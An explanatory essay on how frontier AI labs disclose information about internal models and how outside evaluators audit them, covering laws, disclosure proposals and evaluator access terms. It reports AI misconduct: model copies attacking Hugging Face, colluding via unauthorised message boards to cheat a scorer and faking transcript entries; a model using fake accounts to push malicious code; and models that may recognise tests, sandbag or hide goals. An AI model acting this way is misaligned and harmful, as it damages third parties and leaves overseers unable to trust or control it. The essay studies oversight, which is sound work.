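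The larger problem is that the leader might not use the time, which is why Kokotajlo gave up on this plan. And if a lab does slow down in secret, its rivals can't tell, so they have no reason to follow. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model of two competing firms by researchers at MIT and Columbia. The researchers conclude that a stable slowdown requires some transparency about each firm's technology, and that each firm must be able to see the other as trustworthy and rational.

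The lead-time argument is strongest for a lab that is far ahead and willing to stop. Even that lab mainly needs to protect its weights and methods, and it could protect them while letting outsiders check whether its model is aligned.

### What to disclose, and to whom

The dangers of disclosure depend on what a lab reveals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing four kinds of information about any model that a lab uses for sensitive work such as AI research, even if the public can use it too.

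| Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Shows how fast AI is advancing inside the lab | Rivals may race harder if they see computing power moving to internal research | Public summaries, with sensitive figures for regulators or auditors only |
| Usage | Shows how much harm an accident could do | Reveals how the lab works and may bring bad publicity | Public list of broad uses, with details for trusted outsiders |
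| Safety mitigations | Lets experts look for weaknesses | Helps attackers or a misaligned model get round the safeguards | Openness about alignment training, with confidential details of monitoring |
| Governance | Shows who can use the model and how the lab handles problems | Labs may avoid looking closely at themselves if they must publish the results | Public summaries and confidential reviews |

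Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures that they think would cost companies little:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last of these would help outsiders judge how easily a model could tamper with the training of its successor. None of the four would require a lab to reveal its weights or the details of its methods. Nobody has measured how much such disclosures help competitors, so the judgement that the risks are manageable is based on argument and on examples of what labs already publish.

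California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every quarter, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

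New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements for a framework and confidential quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories write model reports for the EU's AI Office that describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

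These rules cover internal use, so a lab could not avoid them the way OpenBrain avoids outside testing in AI 2027. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a lab must disclose. Quarterly summaries could also come too late in a fast intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, the leak comes only about a month after Agent-4 arrives, so the whole crisis could fall between two reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report after every significant change in how a lab uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days.

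SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, so a lab could understate a risk without anyone being able to check. Charnock and colleagues think labs have little incentive to do this, because their published claims leave a record that regulators can use against them. That record may discourage a lab from hiding what it knows, but it won't reveal misalignment the lab has missed.

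## What outside access has found, and what labs still withhold

### Searching for a planted goal

Anthropic has run a controlled test of how much access auditors need. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated judges used in its training, even by exploiting their errors. Four teams that did not know the goal had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

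Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would be in the fourth team's position. Thousands of people asking questions might succeed where one small team failed, but a trial with four teams can't show whether they would. The trial was also easier than real auditing, because Marks and colleagues had instilled the goal partly through documents describing the judges' errors. A team with the training data could find those documents, which wouldn't exist for a goal that developed by accident.

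Auditors did worse in a later game, which the UK's AI Security Institute described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). One group trained five models, some of them to underperform in certain conditions. The auditors could look inside the models and retrain them, but still could not reliably tell which ones had been trained to underperform.

### What outsiders have noticed in real models

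In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 700 copies of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the sequence from a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it to ask about the attack. On 19 July OpenAI identified a break-in on its own systems and linked it to the hacking tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the break-in and the attack on Hugging Face were part of the same incident.

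So OpenAI took four days after the announcement to learn that its own models were the attackers. Secrecy doesn't explain much of that delay, since OpenAI controlled the records of the tests. The outsider who noticed was a victim, not a reviewer. If the models had stayed within OpenAI's network, no victim would have raised the alarm.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, afterwards spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 model copies had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had received tasks that happened to be impossible, and they were working together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 95% of the copies in the attack were of an internal research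 model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Testing only finished models before release could not have caught this, because the main model involved was never going to be released. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argues that outsiders should assess training runs as well. It concedes that a lab knows far more about its own training than an outsider could learn, but says that working out how a model comes to scheme against its developers takes different skills, which outside evaluators could build by working with several labs. They could examine sensitive material and publish only their conclusion.

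The visit to OpenAI shows how much such work depends on the lab's cooperation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. The three investigators didn't have time to read everything, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They caught the copies making mistakes and could not rule out that the copies had lied. They estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, though every case they found was small and obvious.

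Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If staff knew that at the time, part of OpenAI's problem was that it responded slowly to behaviour it already knew about. The investigators didn't determine whether this was the case, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope.

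The UK's AI Security Institute found a problem while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it had asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

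The flaw was common enough for a small team to find. If the model misbehaves in 21% of runs, ten independent runs have about a 90% chance of exposing it. The test set-up mattered more than the number of testers. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice until this incident, and Anthropic had disabled the safeguards that come with its public models.

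Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer ones behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test, in which case the improvement may not carry over to real work. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators and behave differently once in use, and concluded that evaluators need deeper access. Outside tests without such access may therefore become less informative as models improve.

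An outside review can also help before the reviewers have looked at anything, because preparing for it can lead a lab's staff to find their own mistakes. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got onto the internet during a hacking test and broke into real systems, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that this search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR's review, and the batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

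### When the public version differs from the private one

Alexander feared that a lab would publish a different safety case from the one it relied on. METR has since been able to compare the public and private versions of a similar document, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the private version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence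 suggested.

A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true. The reassurance about capabilities is also temporary, because the next models will be able to do more.

The two versions, which Brinsa (2026) compared in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, also differed on how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than double, while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

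These differences are less extreme than the faked document Alexander imagined. But in both cases the public version was more comforting, and someone with access to the private version had to point this out.

### The terms on which evaluators work

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its anonymous sources said the labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having lab staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Such a ban would undercut Apollo's hope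 of pooling expertise across labs.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR staff would get access close to an employee's, much as bank examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic could require narrow redactions to METR's reports but could not veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators would get less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements a month later with METR, Apollo, and two firms that study the workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what they will do:

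- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

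| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | What the lab can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR | The private version of Anthropic's risk report | Veto it or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither |
| Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI | More than 1,000 transcripts, and interviews with nine researchers | Redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms |
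| Anthropic's terms for METR from October | Close to what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| OpenAI's terms for its four assessors | Models, data and records within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

On paper, Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous than OpenAI's, because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow up on something nobody expected. When the scope is agreed in advance, the lab has to know roughly where a problem might be before the evaluators arrive. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the scheme falls short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He adds that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

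Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a lab sees the questions in a private test, it could train its models on them and spoil the test. That would be easier if lab staff watched evaluators at work.

More access won't help if evaluators can't turn it into something others can use, an objection that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Labs also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Wijk and colleagues disclosed, unusually, that they had worried a harsh report might discourage labs from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

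Labs can also refuse a test. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. The refusal came five weeks after the institute published its findings on Mythos 5, although the timing alone doesn't show that the findings led to it. A minister told an MP in December that the institute still had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). A tester that needs a lab's consent can't guarantee that it will examine every model.

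### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest case of safety evidence conflicting with trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

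METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

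Defenders of secrecy can point out that the public did learn the conclusion. Anthropic shared internal data that no outsider had seen, and might not have done so without the right to redact. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Rivals would also want to copy the details of how AI speeds up research, so publishing them might have sped up the race that worries Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

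Critics of secrecy can reply that readers have to take the most important part on trust. The public evidence is mainly benchmark scores, which METR estimates have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From these figures alone, an outsider could argue that the pace of progress has barely changed or that it has nearly tripled.

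METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put them together. More readers would help most with evidence like this. Cotra's evidence transparency would require publishing it, and a verdict from METR wouldn't be enough.

Secrecy about internal models had already misled people. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out. METR's staff and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators at OpenAI, are among the best-informed outsiders in the field, yet Mowshowitz adds that the staff had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

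A third option is to show the evidence to overseers in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena it. In Britain, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

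Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The reason Anthropic gave METR does not easily justify refusing his request, because a document that only a committee reads can accelerate other developers only if somebody leaks it. That risk is real, but Anthropic already accepts it with METR's staff. The committee would still need experts to interpret the evidence, which specialists had found ambiguous.

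Outside assessments don't always run into this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The conflict seems sharpest when evidence of danger also shows how to make faster progress, a point one of Reuters' sources made about arguments over redactions. Research automation, the subject AI 2027 depends on most, is a clear example.

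### Whether findings change what labs do

Outside criticism has changed what labs write. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its argument about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's criticism of the August report may have had a larger effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for accelerating research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so METR's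 review was not the stated reason.

Changes in how labs train and use their models are harder to attribute to outside review, because the slowdowns in reinforcement learning followed public incidents. OpenAI also told the investigators that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. No real case has yet tested whether a lab would obey outsiders who told it to stop when the evidence was circumstantial and a rival was close behind, as in AI 2027's 6–4 vote.

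Pausing a model's release also doesn't necessarily change what happens inside the lab. The lab can keep using the model for its own research, which is the use that Patel and Kokotajlo fear most. The MP whose question the British minister answered in December had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model.

Employees could tell outsiders about such things, but they may lose their jobs for it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

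Whether the dismissals hurt safety depends on what the researchers shared. A company has good reason to punish someone for giving away its training methods, but much less reason to punish someone for sharing a warning about a model if it gave staff no permitted way to do so. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo's proposal would have protected the three researchers in either case, because it would let employees criticise a safety case in public but does not mention sharing confidential material.

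Even so, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious just as outside assessors arrive. Someone who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer Apollo's questions narrowly or wait for a manager's approval. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish an employee's account on that person's word alone, which reduces the risk of an accidental leak. It also means that when an employee's account is the only evidence of a problem, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it.
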